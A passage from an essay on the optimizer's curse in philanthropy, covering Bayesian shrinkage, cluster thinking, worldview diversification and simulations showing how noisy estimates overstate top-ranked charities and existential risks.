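A fixed factor of 0.13 would have given 3% for the earliest survey and 0.9% for the latest, below the prior. Recalculating the update for each survey avoids both problems.

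GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, explains why GiveWell makes no general correction to its final results. GiveWell believes most of its inputs already include enough skepticism, so correcting the final figure as well would count the same doubts twice. For example, it takes trial results for seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value but discounts those for vitamin A because the trials are weaker and the mechanism is less clear. GiveWell also finds the plausibility of an effect on income easier to judge than that of a deworming program's overall cost-effectiveness.

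As with the nuclear war input in the food model, this approach works only if the corrected inputs also give a believable result. When a result looks implausible, GiveWell says it should reexamine the inputs instead of applying a blanket discount.

In a 2023 review, GiveWell found inputs that it should have treated with more skepticism. Based on very noisy tests of insecticide resistance, it had reduced its estimate of the effectiveness of mosquito nets by 59% in Chad but by only 14% in neighboring Nigeria. It planned to pull such figures toward a regional average or use a model that does so.

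Noah Haber, a winner of a GiveWell contest for criticism of its work, proposed ranking programs by a low percentile of their distributions, such as the 20th. GiveWell rejected this because its estimates already included skeptical adjustments, so the rule would penalize uncertain programs too heavily. If it removed those adjustments, it would prefer to shrink the final figures toward a prior for each program. titotal wasn't fully convinced by GiveWell's position, because a program that remains much more uncertain than another after equal scrutiny would still be ranked on the same basis. That is a problem only if the adjustments to the more uncertain program's inputs were too small, but GiveWell acknowledges that it can't tell, since it doesn't observe the true effects.

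GiveWell has begun to compare its forecasts with later estimates, which gives some indication of their accuracy. According to GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), a vaccination program that it expected to prevent 4,300 deaths probably prevented 7,900, mainly because it cost half as much per child as expected. For a vitamin A program, the estimate fell from 2,200 deaths prevented to 450. Together, the two programs prevented an estimated 28% more deaths than forecast, but the geometric mean of their ratios of later estimate to forecast is only 0.61, so the direction of the average error depends on how one averages. The later figures are also model estimates, and GiveWell corrected a calculation error in its review of the vaccination program within two weeks.

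In GiveWell's June 2026 webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better*, staff said that only about a third as many people used a water treatment program as they had expected. Cohen called the estimates behind grant decisions "pretty noisy" and described looking for evidence outside the models and learning from past grants in response, much as in the 2023 plan. Cohen did not mention a general correction for the optimizer's curse.

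### Tests in online experiments

Technology companies have much better data for testing shrinkage. They run thousands of randomized experiments on their products, launch the changes that appear to work, and sometimes repeat an experiment on new users. They can also estimate the size of the error in each result from the number of users and how much their behavior varies.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, used 167 experiments at Meta that the company had repeated on new samples. They learned the spread of true effects from past experiments, which is possible because the observed variance is the sum of the true variance and the known error variance. They then compared each original estimate, with and without shrinkage, with the result of the repeat:

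| Method | Average absolute difference from the repeat, × 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No correction | 1.280 |
| Same prior for every experiment | 1.121 |
| Hybrid method | 1.012 |

The shared prior reduced the average difference by 12%, and the hybrid method reduced it by 21%. Even a perfect forecast of the true effects would have left some difference, because the repeats have errors of their own.

The hybrid method shrinks unusually large effects less. With a prior mean of zero, it replaces the prior variance τ² with (V² + τ²)/4, where V is the estimate. If τ and the standard error σ are both 1, a shared prior keeps half of every estimate, while the hybrid method keeps a third of an estimate of 1 and 96% of an estimate of 10. This helped at Meta because some changes had real, exceptional effects that the shared prior shrank too much. In simulations with very long-tailed true effects, shrinkage toward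 a shared bell-curve prior did worse than no correction.

This method is unsuitable for speculative grants because it relies on errors that don't grow with the estimate. If the error is as large as the claim, the same formula keeps about 20% of the claim, however large the claim is, so Pascal's mugger could succeed by naming a bigger number.

Even a correct prior doesn't deal with every kind of selection. Mudd and colleagues give the example of a company that tests a single change repeatedly and estimates its effect from only the successful runs. The same problem would arise if a grant proposal's supporters commissioned several models and showed a funder only the most favorable one.

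The method that gives the least biased estimate of the winner's performance isn't always the best one for choosing the winner. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) simulated experiments in which a manager picks the treatment with the best result, some of them based on data from a testing platform. When treatments differed slightly or moderately, cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose and another to estimate, gave the least biased forecasts of the winner's performance. When the differences were large, the uncorrected estimates gave better forecasts. The uncorrected estimates were also best for choosing the treatment whenever the treatments really differed, because they used all the data to find the winner.

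Berman and colleagues also tested resampling corrections, including one that Xu and colleagues applied to the winner's curse in 2025. The results depended heavily on the settings, and the best settings varied with the size of the true differences. None of this contradicts the case for shrinkage in grantmaking. The treatments in Berman's study had equally noisy outcomes, so a Bayesian correction changes their ranking little, but a funder comparing food with alignment research can't assume equal noise.

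### When nobody can supply a prior

Meta can learn its prior from past experiments, but nobody has a record of hundreds of averted catastrophes from which to learn one. This is the basis of the main objection to Bayesian corrections in philanthropy. Christian Smith, a former GiveWell analyst, made the objection in a 2019 Coverage Critic essay, *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. A *wrong-way reduction*, a term from the writer David Chapman, is a proposed solution to a hard problem that requires something people usually don't have. The Bayesian correction requires a prior, and Smith argues that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution".

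To show how arbitrary such numbers can be, Christian Smith guesses the chance that someone will develop a computer emulation of a whole human brain in his lifetime. He starts with 1 in 10,000, changes this to 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. He thinks treating guesses like these like the odds of a coin toss gives people false confidence in their method. He also criticizes Karnofsky for calling intuitive judgment a Bayesian adjustment, since anyone who could describe a prior distribution could do the calculation.

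The foundation's example shows how much could depend on such a guess. If the estimate is 60 points and its errors are within a factor of 6, raising the prior median from 2 to 200 raises the posterior median from 7 to 127. After shrinkage, people whose prior medians differ by a factor of 100 would still reach results that differ by a factor of 18.

A small change in the prior median can reverse a ranking, and few people could explain why they had chosen, say, 20 instead of 25. In the earlier comparison, where food's errors were within a factor of 2 and alignment's within a factor of 16, food led by 37 points to 33 when the prior median was 20. If the median is 25 and the prior is equally wide in factors, alignment leads by 39.6 points to 39.1.

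One reply is that a funder can't avoid the problem by leaving the prior out. Ranking by raw estimates gives the same order as setting B to 1 for every option, which treats a guess about alignment research as if it were as reliable as a large trial. A commenter on the forum post of *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* made the related point that the value of AI safety research is far more uncertain than the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash, and that such differences in reliability can make the top-ranked option a poor choice. Christian Smith could accept this, because he doesn't recommend trusting the raw estimates either.

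A stronger version of the reply is that every decision implies some probabilities. The essay quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, who argued that people have to turn all their uncertainty into probabilities to act. Christian Smith disagrees, since people can make decisions without probability theory. An observer could work out which priors would justify the foundation's spending, but the foundation may not have held those priors, and working them out afterward would not have helped it choose.

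A more practical reply is that the foundation may not need an exact prior. It can repeat the calculation with every prior that seems reasonable and see whether the ranking changes. If food stayed ahead for all prior medians between 2 and 200, the foundation could act without choosing one. In the example, the ranking by posterior mean changes when the median reaches about 24.5, so the objection stands, and the foundation needs some other reason to choose. Christian Smith suggests consulting experts who think in different ways, favoring options that look good under several models, and funding work whose results can show whether a model was right.

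## The case for cluster thinking and for dividing the money

A funder who follows Christian Smith's advice to consult several models still has to decide what to do when the models disagree. Cluster thinking doesn't require a prior. It limits how much weight an uncertain model can get, so one extreme estimate can't determine the choice.

### A vaccine charity and space colonization

In the 2014 GiveWell post that introduced the two terms, Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose basic research might improve the odds that people eventually colonize space.

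A sequence thinker estimates the lives each charity saves per dollar and then discounts for doubts. The vaccine estimate loses 50% for possible errors in the costs and evidence, and another 50% for doubts about the organization. The research estimate loses 95% because the calculation is speculative, 75% for doubts about the organization, 80% because experts seem to prefer the vaccine charity, and 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better track record. These discounts leave a quarter of the vaccine estimate and 1/8,000 of the research estimate, which favors vaccines by a factor of 2,000. The research charity still wins in Karnofsky's example, because a guess about how many people might one day live in space can easily outweigh that factor.

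A cluster thinker considers the same facts, including both calculations. The vaccine estimate is good and unlikely to be badly wrong, so it counts heavily in favor of vaccines. The research estimate is higher but so uncertain that it counts only a little in favor of research. The quality of the organization, expert opinion and the track record are all fairly reliable and favor vaccines, so the cluster thinker chooses the vaccine charity.

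The sequence thinker's discounts are large but fixed, so doubling the number of future people doubles the value of the research. The cluster thinker limits the weight given to an uncertain argument, so beyond some point a bigger number makes no difference. In Karnofsky's illustration, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than if the claimed ratio were 10. The limit depends on *robustness*, roughly the chance that a conclusion would survive more information and better thinking. Both thinkers would act on a sufficiently robust calculation.

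Karnofsky also describes *regression to normality*, a tendency to require more robust arguments for stranger actions. One way to apply this is to treat "conventional wisdom is correct" as one more perspective. Regression to normality is separate from the cap, since an estimate of any size can support either a strange or an ordinary action.

### The effect of a cap in numbers

Suppose a donor is choosing between a tutoring program and research on a new type of battery, and weighs five perspectives equally. The figures are invented. The log ratio is the base-10 logarithm of how many times better the research is, so negative numbers favor tutoring.

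| Perspective | Verdict | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness model | Research is 100,000 times better | 5.00 |
| Results of past research grants | Research is 2 times better | 0.30 |
| Quality of the organizations | Tutoring is 2 times better | −0.30 |
| Expert opinion | Tutoring is 3 times better | −0.48 |
| Track record of similar projects | Tutoring is 10 times better | −1.00 |

If *r* is a perspective's log ratio, *w* its weight and *L* the limit, then

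capped average = Σ *w* × max(−*L*, min(*L*, *r*)) / Σ *w*

With *L* = 1, no perspective can count for more than a factor of ten, so the model's 5.00 becomes 1.00 and the other entries stay the same.

| Method | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.70 | Research is 5 times better |
| Capped average | −0.10 | Tutoring is 1.2 times better |
| Median | −0.30 | Tutoring is 2 times better |

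The model alone determines which option wins under the plain average. Under the cap, tutoring would win by the same margin whether the model's estimate for research was ten times or a billion times its estimate for tutoring.

Even the plain average is far more cautious than ranking by expected value. If each perspective had a one-in-five chance of being right, and tutoring were worth the same under all of them, the research would have 20,000 times the expected value of tutoring.

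### How a cap differs from shrinkage

Shrinkage needs a prior and an error size, while a cap needs weights and a limit. The two methods also treat claims of different sizes differently. The next table uses the lognormal shrinkage formula with a prior median ratio of 1 and a shrinkage factor of 0.2:

| Claimed ratio | Posterior median after shrinkage | After a tenfold cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 10 |
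| 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 billion | 100 | 10 |

Both methods turn a claim of 100,000 into 10, but shrinkage also discounts the modest claim heavily, and its result keeps rising as the claim grows. Bayesian adjustment acts more like a cap if the error grows in proportion to the claim and the prior has heavy tails. With the Cauchy prior, for example, the adjusted value leveled off.

Cluster thinking also produces less information. Karnofsky notes that it often leads to a decision without settling what the decision-maker believes about anything else. The donor can't use a capped average of −0.10 to judge whether tutoring is worth paying for at all, or how far its results are likely to fall short of the estimate.

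Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, tried to give cluster thinking a Bayesian basis. Each model yields an expected value *e*, and *u* is the standard deviation of the change one would expect if someone improved the model. With independent bell curves, the combined value is

Σ(*e*/*u*²) / Σ(1/*u*²)

If there are two models and one is the prior, this is the ordinary shrinkage formula, which doesn't by itself limit how far a claim can raise the combined estimate. Combining a reliable estimate of 10 ± 1 with a claim of 1,000,000 ± 100 gives 110, and a larger claim with the same error would give more. The claim loses its influence only if its error is about as large as the claim itself. Karnofsky assumes such an error in an example about a donation that supposedly saves 10⁵⁰ lives, where the uncertainty covers nearly the whole range from zero upward.

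Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, objected in a comment on the GiveWell post that the formula combines estimates of 1,000 ± 10 and 10,000 ± 100 into about 1,089, even though a value that low is almost impossible under the second model. Karnofsky defended the result because the first model has a much narrower error range. Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, argued that when two models with such narrow ranges differ this much, one of them is probably badly wrong. That seems right, since the two figures are about 90 standard deviations apart. The donor should look for the mistake before combining them.

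### Karnofsky's reasons for a limit

Karnofsky's first argument is that one bad or missing step can ruin a long chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson supported signing up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, with ten propositions that he considered 50% to 80% likely. If each has a 65% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 1.3%. If one of them really had a chance of 1 in 100,000, that estimate would be 65,000 times too high. Karnofsky expects such mistakes to make unusual plans look too good more often than too bad, because people tend to overlook conditions the plan depends on.

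Karnofsky also appeals to forecasting, where combined predictions tend to be more accurate than individual ones. If one component of a forecaster's system gave a prediction that differed from the others by a factor of 10¹⁰, the forecaster would suspect a coding error. The support from forecasting is weaker than it seems, because it concerns averaging predictions, whereas cluster thinking involves weighing verdicts about what to do. A donor who averaged the five perspectives' predictions and then maximized expected value would still choose the battery research.

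Another argument is that people with impaired judgment can't reliably correct for it. A drunk person who calculates that jumping from a height has a high expected value should distrust the reasoning, however large the supposed benefit. A fixed limit would not depend on the person's impaired judgment, as a discount they chose themselves would. Karnofsky thinks a milder version of this problem affects almost everyone considering a strange and consequential action. He adds that good outcomes often come from effects nobody listed, and that expert opinion and common-sense morality may predict those effects better than an explicit model.

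Karnofsky nevertheless thinks the world needs more sequence thinking. An explicit chain of reasoning is easier to criticize, helps people notice differences of scale and can lead to conclusions that conventional wisdom would have suppressed. He admits he at first resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, including the long-term arguments for reducing global catastrophic risks, because they looked like naive chains of logic. He compromises by using sequence thinking to explore and discuss ideas, and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

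### Objections to the cap

The most serious objection is that a cap ignores differences in scale even when they are real. The commenter Robert Wiblin imagined a space colonization charity that gets the top score for potential impact but loses overall. Scientists then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than they had thought. The charity's score can't go any higher, so the decision stays the same.

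Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking improves the typical outcome but may lower the average, because its failures occur where the stakes are highest. For example, a hypothetical donor chooses 1,000 times between a safe option worth 1 and a speculative one with an estimated value of 100,000. The estimate is right once, and the speculative option is worthless the other 999 times. If the donor always chooses the safe option, they are right 999 times but achieve only 1,000 in total, compared with 100,000 if they always choose the speculative one.

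Karnofsky replied that someone maximizing expected value could also react to the larger universe as Wiblin described, and he denied that cluster thinking helps only the typical outcome. In the invented example, the cap is better on average only if fewer than one in 100,000 such claims are right. Nobody has a record of enough speculative claims to check this. Wiblin's example also shows a drawback of the cap that doesn't depend on how often such claims are right. The cap discards the size of the universe, even if it has been measured reliably, because the measurement is used in an unreliable calculation.

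The weights and the limit are also arbitrary. In the battery example, tutoring wins under any limit below 30-fold and research wins under any higher one, and Karnofsky gives no rule for setting the limit. Beckstead raised a related objection, that a well-run, transparent opera charity might outscore an average vaccination charity. Karnofsky replied that the limit should rise with certainty, so that a highly certain argument can count overwhelmingly. This deals with the opera charity, but it requires judging how certain each perspective is, which is close to estimating the size of the error, as shrinkage requires.

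Perspectives may also share sources. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that adding a slight variation of an existing model can change the combined answer even though it provides almost no new information. If the battery researchers submit a second version of their model with the same result, the capped average changes from −0.10 to +0.09 and research wins. The median becomes zero, which is a tie. A donor could give the two versions a single combined weight, but only after noticing that they are related. Mosquito nets are a better case for the method because, according to the Coverage Critic essay, they are supported by randomized trials, national malaria trends and evidence on individual steps, such as whether insecticides on nets kill mosquitoes.

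A careful sequence model could include the same considerations. Carl Shulman commented that enormous ratios often arise because an analyst counts effects on future generations, or the leverage of political work, for one cause but not the other. Making the strongest case for both causes would bring the estimates closer together. Karnofsky agreed, but replied that the remaining guesses could still change the result, and that cluster thinking had made him skeptical of the enormous ratios before he knew this argument. Such early skepticism is an advantage for someone with little time. Someone with more time should still find the error, because correcting it also improves the estimate.

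Finally, cluster thinking makes it easy to rationalize a decision. Beckstead observed that someone with ten arguments can lose one and still point to the other nine. Karnofsky agreed that this was a danger and thought the transparency of sequence thinking might help against it.

### Asking for enough instead of the most

Ben-Haim proposes another way to choose without a prior, which is to set a minimum acceptable value and choose the option that would still meet it under the largest error. If V is an option's estimate, *s* the scale of its error and *c* the required value, then

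robustness = (V − *c*)/*s*, or zero if this is negative

Suppose the foundation estimates food at 40 points with an error scale of 10, and alignment at 60 with an error scale of 40. If it requires 20 points, food has a robustness of 2 and alignment 1, so it chooses food. If it requires 35, the figures are 0.5 and 0.625, so it chooses alignment. The choice changes at about 33 points. If the foundation required 60 points, alignment's robustness would be zero, because any overestimate would mean missing the requirement.

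In some cases, including bell curves, the most robust option is also the one most likely to meet the requirement. If the foundation treats the errors as bell curves centered on the estimates, food has a 98% chance of reaching 20 points and alignment has an 84% chance. Including the earlier bell-curve prior, whose mean and standard deviation were both 20 points, lowers those chances to 96% and 67%. The rule reduces the advantage of noisy options, but the probabilities it might suggest are too high because it leaves out the prior.

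The rule also requires a funder to find a basis for the minimum requirement and the error scales instead of for a prior. A funder that compares every grant with cash transfers to poor people has a natural minimum. One that wants to do as much good as possible has no obvious minimum, and the rule doesn't count the chance of greatly exceeding the minimum in a grant's favor.

### Spreading money across uncertain options

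Someone who distrusts every ranking may prefer to fund several options. titotal tested this with 30 of the speculative charities from the earlier simulations, dividing the money equally among those with the highest estimates. The more charities shared the money, the smaller the overstatement became, but the number of lives truly saved fell as well. Averages calculated for the same settings show why:

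| Charities funded | Estimated lives saved per million dollars | Lives truly saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 457 | 91 |
| 3 | 374 | 75 |
| 5 | 323 | 65 |
| 10 | 237 | 47 |

The estimates are five times too high in every row. Spreading the money reduces the overstatement only because it adds charities with lower estimates, which are also worse on average.

The result reversed when one charity secretly had errors ten times as large as the others', and a small portfolio did better than the top choice alone. In a rough calculation with an error spread of 2,000 for that charity, it ranks first about 41% of the time but does almost no good on average. Funding only the top charity saves about 55 lives per million dollars, and dividing the money between the top two saves about 67. Identifying and excluding the noisy charity would save about 91. When titotal instead gave the charities errors ranging evenly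 from 1 to 200, spreading the money again saved fewer lives.

So diversifying needs a justification beyond uncertainty, and risk aversion can provide one. In the basic simulation, where a charity can do harm, funding three charities instead of one reduces the chance of a harmful overall result from roughly 16% to 8%, but it also reduces the expected number of lives saved by 18%. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky rejects risk aversion as a motive for a foundation, because a foundation that accomplishes nothing faces no special consequence comparable to an investor's bankruptcy.

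### Diminishing returns and different worldviews

Karnofsky's case for dividing money among worldviews depends mainly on diminishing returns. A *worldview* is his term for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favors one kind of giving, such as helping poor people today, improving the lives of farm animals or preventing global catastrophes. He guesses that, beyond a certain level, giving ten times as much to a cause like farm animal welfare or AI risk would achieve only twice as much.

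A footnote in the forum version, *Worldview diversification*, gives an example with ten worldviews, one five times as good as each of the others. Giving each the same amount produces 5 + 9 = 14 units of good. If ten times the money does twice as much good, putting it all into the best one produces 2 × 5 = 10. On these assumptions, concentrating the money does more good than splitting it equally only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

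An equal split isn't best either. If a tenfold increase in funding always doubles the result, the best worldview should get about 53% of the money and the other nine about 5% each, which produces 15.7 units. If the best worldview were 100 times as good as the others, it should get about 99%.

The footnote then adds two mistaken estimates, so that one unknown worldview is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. Spreading the money now produces at least 1,008 units, compared with about 208 from concentrating it. This advantage still depends on diminishing returns, not on uncertainty alone. Without diminishing returns, concentrating would produce an average of 1,040 units and spreading about 1,011. The possible mistakes matter because they make the expected values nearly equal, at 104 for the apparent best and about 101 for each of the others, so there is little to lose by spreading.

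Cluster thinking also enters the argument here. All things considered, Karnofsky regards the plausible worldviews as having expected values "in the same ballpark". He accepts that diminishing returns probably wouldn't justify diversification if one worldview offered opportunities orders of magnitude better. A funder who takes the published ratios of 100 or 400 literally therefore can't rely on this argument for diversifying.

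Karnofsky gives further reasons for dividing the money that apply mainly to large organizations. Staff who already know several fields can redirect money quickly if the organization changes its mind, and several independent long shots show more about its judgment than a single one. People with different values might also agree, before knowing who would be rich, that whoever ended up with most of the money should support the others' causes too. He doesn't recommend worldview diversification to someone giving $100,000 a year or less.

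Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, which draws on the 2016 article, emphasizes moral disagreement more. It argues that there may be no common scale for comparing animal suffering with human welfare, and acknowledges that dividing the money won't maximize impact by any single standard.

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that the simple version implies inconsistent relative values between causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a foundation has separate budgets for health and animals. In both years, the last $1,000 in the health budget buys 10 units of health. The last $1,000 in the animal budget buys 100 units of animal welfare in the first year and 400 in the second. Moving $1,000 from animals to health in the first year and back in the second would leave total health unchanged and add 300 units of animal welfare. Moral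 disagreement can't justify missing this gain, since neither worldview loses from the exchange. The foundation could avoid the problem by allowing trades between the budgets.

The moral argument has little force in a choice between food resilience and alignment research, because both fall under Coefficient Giving's worldview on global catastrophic risks. The case for dividing money between them depends more on how quickly the returns to each diminish.

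## Whether wide spreads show real differences or estimation error

Estimates for speculative options often differ by orders of magnitude. If the options themselves differ that much, very high estimates mostly reflect real value, and a funder loses little by ranking the raw figures. But if the spread comes mostly from estimation error, the funder should shrink very high estimates or limit their weight. The three approaches differ mainly on which of these is the case.

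Suppose a funder sees a set of estimates with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and one option's estimate is 1,000 times the typical one. The funder could see these same estimates whether real differences account for 90% of the variance on a log scale or only 10%. After lognormal shrinkage, the option's estimate is about 500 times that of a typical option in the first case, but only about twice in the second.

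### A simulated ranking of threats

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulated an analyst who ranks 100 threats by the probability that each will wipe out humanity. The program draws each threat's true probability from a *power law*, a distribution whose density at μ is proportional to μ^(−*a*) above some minimum. The exponent *a* is 2 and the minimum is 1 in 10 million, so half the threats are less than twice as dangerous as the minimum, and one in a hundred is more than 100 times as dangerous. The program then multiplies each true probability by a random error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude and picks the highest result.

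In one run, the top threat appeared to have a 6.64% chance of causing extinction, but its true chance was 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the median overstatement was about 60,000-fold. The figure in the post's title is 50,000, and a later set of runs gave about 100,000.

The size of the errors and the number of threats are nearly enough to produce this result by themselves. The last column below is calculated for equally dangerous threats. It uses the median of the highest error, which is slightly lower than the average used in the earlier table for multiplicative errors.

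| Number of threats | Median overstatement in titotal's runs | Median overstatement if all threats were equally dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 60,000 to 100,000 | 84,000 |
| 1,000 | about 1 million | 2.5 million |

With an exponent of 2, the true probabilities have a standard deviation of only 0.43 orders of magnitude, so errors account for over 95% of the variance in the estimates. The simulation fairly represents ranking under those conditions, but it can't show whether errors account for so much of the variance in real estimates.

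titotal varied the other inputs too. Raising the exponent from 2 to 4 made little difference, because errors already dominated, while lowering it to 1.5 reduced the overstatement noticeably. As a rule of thumb, each extra order of magnitude of error multiplied it by about 100. Even an analyst who underestimated every threat 1,000-fold on average still overstated the top one about tenfold. With 1,000 threats, an exponent of 3 and errors of three orders of magnitude, the overstatement reached a trillion. (This is possible only if the top threat's true probability is below one in a trillion, far under the original minimum.) When all the inputs favored the analyst at once, the overstatement could disappear.

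In another test, 50 of the threats were "grounded", with errors of one order of magnitude, and 50 were "speculative", with errors of two orders. The true probabilities for both groups came from the same power law. In the median case, the top speculative threat appeared 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was actually a quarter as dangerous.

titotal compares this with a 2020 book by Toby Ord, which put the existential risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. Since 100 is less than 175, someone who accepted Ord's figures but considered the one for AI much noisier could reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the greater threat. The comparison is loose, because the simulation picks the highest of 50 estimates from each group and Ord's figures are for two particular threats. It also assumes that speculative threats vary in true danger no more than grounded ones do,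 as the earlier charity simulation did.

### Typical values and expected values

All these results are medians, but a funder who ranks by expected value needs averages, and with a power law the two can differ greatly. In the main simulation, the top threat's median true probability is about 0.0001%. A rough calculation that caps true probabilities at 100% puts its average at about 0.004%, 40 times as high, because the top threat is occasionally very dangerous. The top grounded threat is four times as dangerous as the top speculative one in the median case, but a little less than twice as dangerous on average.

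A general formula makes the difference clearer. Let *v* be the variance of the natural logarithm of the error, and θ the natural logarithm of the true value μ. If μ has a density proportional to μ^(−*a*), then θ has a density proportional to exp(−(*a* − 1)θ). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the bell curve for the error, so after an estimate of V, the probability of each θ is proportional to

exp(−(*a* − 1)θ) × exp(−(ln V − θ)²/2*v*)

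Completing the square gives a bell curve with variance *v*, centered on ln V − (*a* − 1)*v*. The belief about μ is therefore lognormal, and its mean is exp(*v*/2) times its median:

- posterior median = V × exp(−(*a* − 1)*v*)
- posterior mean = V × exp(−(*a* − 1.5)*v*)

These formulas ignore the minimum and the 100% limit on probabilities. Within those limits, the funder divides all equally noisy estimates by the same factor, whereas a lognormal prior reduces higher estimates by larger factors. The table gives the divisors.

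| Exponent *a* | Median, errors of half an order of magnitude | Mean, errors of half an order of magnitude | Median, errors of one order of magnitude | Mean, errors of one order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 200 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 7.3 | 40,000 | 2,800 |

With an exponent of 1.5, an option's expected value equals its estimate. Most options are much worse than their estimates, but the few that are much better offset them exactly. A funder with this prior could therefore rank grounded and speculative options by their raw estimates. With an exponent below 1.5, the expected value would be higher than the estimate.

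The threshold of 1.5 applies to estimates that are as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low. If the analyst has scaled the estimates down so that they average to the true value, both formulas gain a factor of exp(*v*/2) and the threshold rises to 2, which is the exponent in titotal's main simulation.

Because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, this result is weaker for very dangerous threats. With an estimate of 5%, an exponent of 1.5 and errors of one order of magnitude, the formula leaves the expected probability at 5%, but 44% of that figure comes from probabilities above 100%. Excluding them lowers it to 2.8%. With errors of two orders of magnitude, excluding them lowers it to about 0.25%, which is still about 2,000 times the median.

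The choice between an exponent of 1.5 and one of 2 can therefore matter as much as anything specific to the threat, and nobody has data that would settle it. titotal chose a power law because earthquakes, wars, terrorist attacks and many other hazards roughly follow one, usually with an exponent between 2 and 3. But those exponents describe large and small events of one kind, and they may not apply to a comparison between asteroids and AI. titotal thinks the argument is most likely to fail here. A commenter, MaxReith, pointed out that causes of death in the United States follow a similar pattern, with 22 causes each responsible for 1% to 10% of deaths and many more for smaller shares. That comparison covers different causes, but all of them are common enough for their deaths to be counted.

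### Do the assumptions decide the answer?

Another commenter, dan.pandori, argued that the choice of inputs fully explained the result, because the true probabilities in the simulation spanned about two orders of magnitude and the errors about eight. In dan.pandori's view, the most and least worrying existential risks surely differ by far more than a factor of 100. titotal replied by running the simulation with an exponent of 1.5 and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude. In one run, the most dangerous threat was seven orders of magnitude worse than the least dangerous, and over many runs the median overstatement was still more than 100-fold. dan.pandori conceded that the case for smaller errors was weak.

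The power-law formula gives a median overstatement of about 390 for those inputs, but it leaves the expected value unchanged, except for the effect of the limit at 100%. So the reply defends the claim that top estimates are usually much too high. A funder who ranks by expected value could accept that claim and still fund the same threat.

Jack_S objected that the simulation excludes very dangerous threats by assumption and can't take account of evidence. Under its prior, the chance that a given threat has a true probability above 1% is 1 in 100,000, and the chance that any of the 100 does is about 1 in 1,000. titotal notes that the prior's minimum probability doesn't affect the overstatement, and chose it partly so that the top estimates would be around 5%, like published ones. But the minimum needed to produce a 5% top estimate depends on the size of the errors. If they are only one order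 of magnitude, the minimum has to be about 1 in 37,000, and the chance that at least one threat really exceeds 1% rises to 24%. So two lists can have the same top estimate even if the chance that a serious threat exists is very different.

titotal defends cutting an estimate by orders of magnitude without new evidence about the threat, on the grounds that coming first in a noisy ranking is itself information. A bidder who wins an auction similarly learns that others valued the item less. This is a good argument for someone who doesn't know the prior. But if the analyst knows the prior and the errors are independent, the rank adds nothing to the estimate. The correction depends on V, *a* and *v*, not on how many other threats the analyst considered, so it applies even to people who have estimated only the risk from AI. If threats above 5% are extremely rare, a noisy estimate of 5% is probably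 too high even for a threat chosen at random.

Jim Buhler questioned whether any prior could cover causes as different as global health and extinction. Someone who knows many health programs has good reason to doubt a new one that appears ten times better than the rest. But Buhler saw no reason to expect work on existential risk to be about as valuable as a typical health program, and expected it to rank far above or far below one.

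That expectation is a very wide prior with most of its weight at the two ends. Someone who holds it should correct a high estimate very little, unless the estimate is too noisy to show which end is right. Buhler's objection therefore depends on the size of the real differences too. A funder can also use a separate prior for each cause, but then has to decide where to center each one, and that decision may determine the ranking.

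To set a prior, an analyst must also be able to describe what it covers. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that nobody can list all the catastrophes that advanced AI might cause, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the set of outcomes is unknown. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. This would give an analyst more cases to compare, but the underwriters' estimates for unprecedented events would have unknown errors.

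### How much forecasters disagree

In principle, one could separate real differences from errors as Meta did for its experiments, by subtracting the variance of the errors from the variance of the estimates. Forecasters' disagreement about a single threat is a natural measure of error, since real differences between threats can't cause it. But it doesn't capture errors that all the forecasters share.

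Suppose the estimates for different threats have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and forecasters' estimates for the same threat have a standard deviation of one. Subtracting the second variance from the first leaves a standard deviation of 1.7 orders of magnitude for real differences between threats. But if the forecasters also share errors about each threat, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude across threats, that falls to about 0.9.

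According to titotal, AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI within about five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Such a range can make the errors look more important than they are, because a funder would treat 1 in 100 billion and 1 in 100 million alike. The funder needs to know how many forecasters are near 10% and how many are near zero.

Wording can change the answers almost as much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. The paper's own survey found that AI researchers who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates, so they may be less easily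 swayed by wording.

Ord has said that his figures could be wrong by about a factor of 3, which is a much smaller error than titotal assumes. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* discusses this statement and doubts that anyone can be so precise on this subject. If a factor of 3 is the standard deviation and the power law has an exponent of 2, the median falls by a factor of 3.3 and the mean by 1.8. Most of the difference between these corrections and titotal's 60,000 comes from the assumed size of the errors.

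### What happened when forecasters debated

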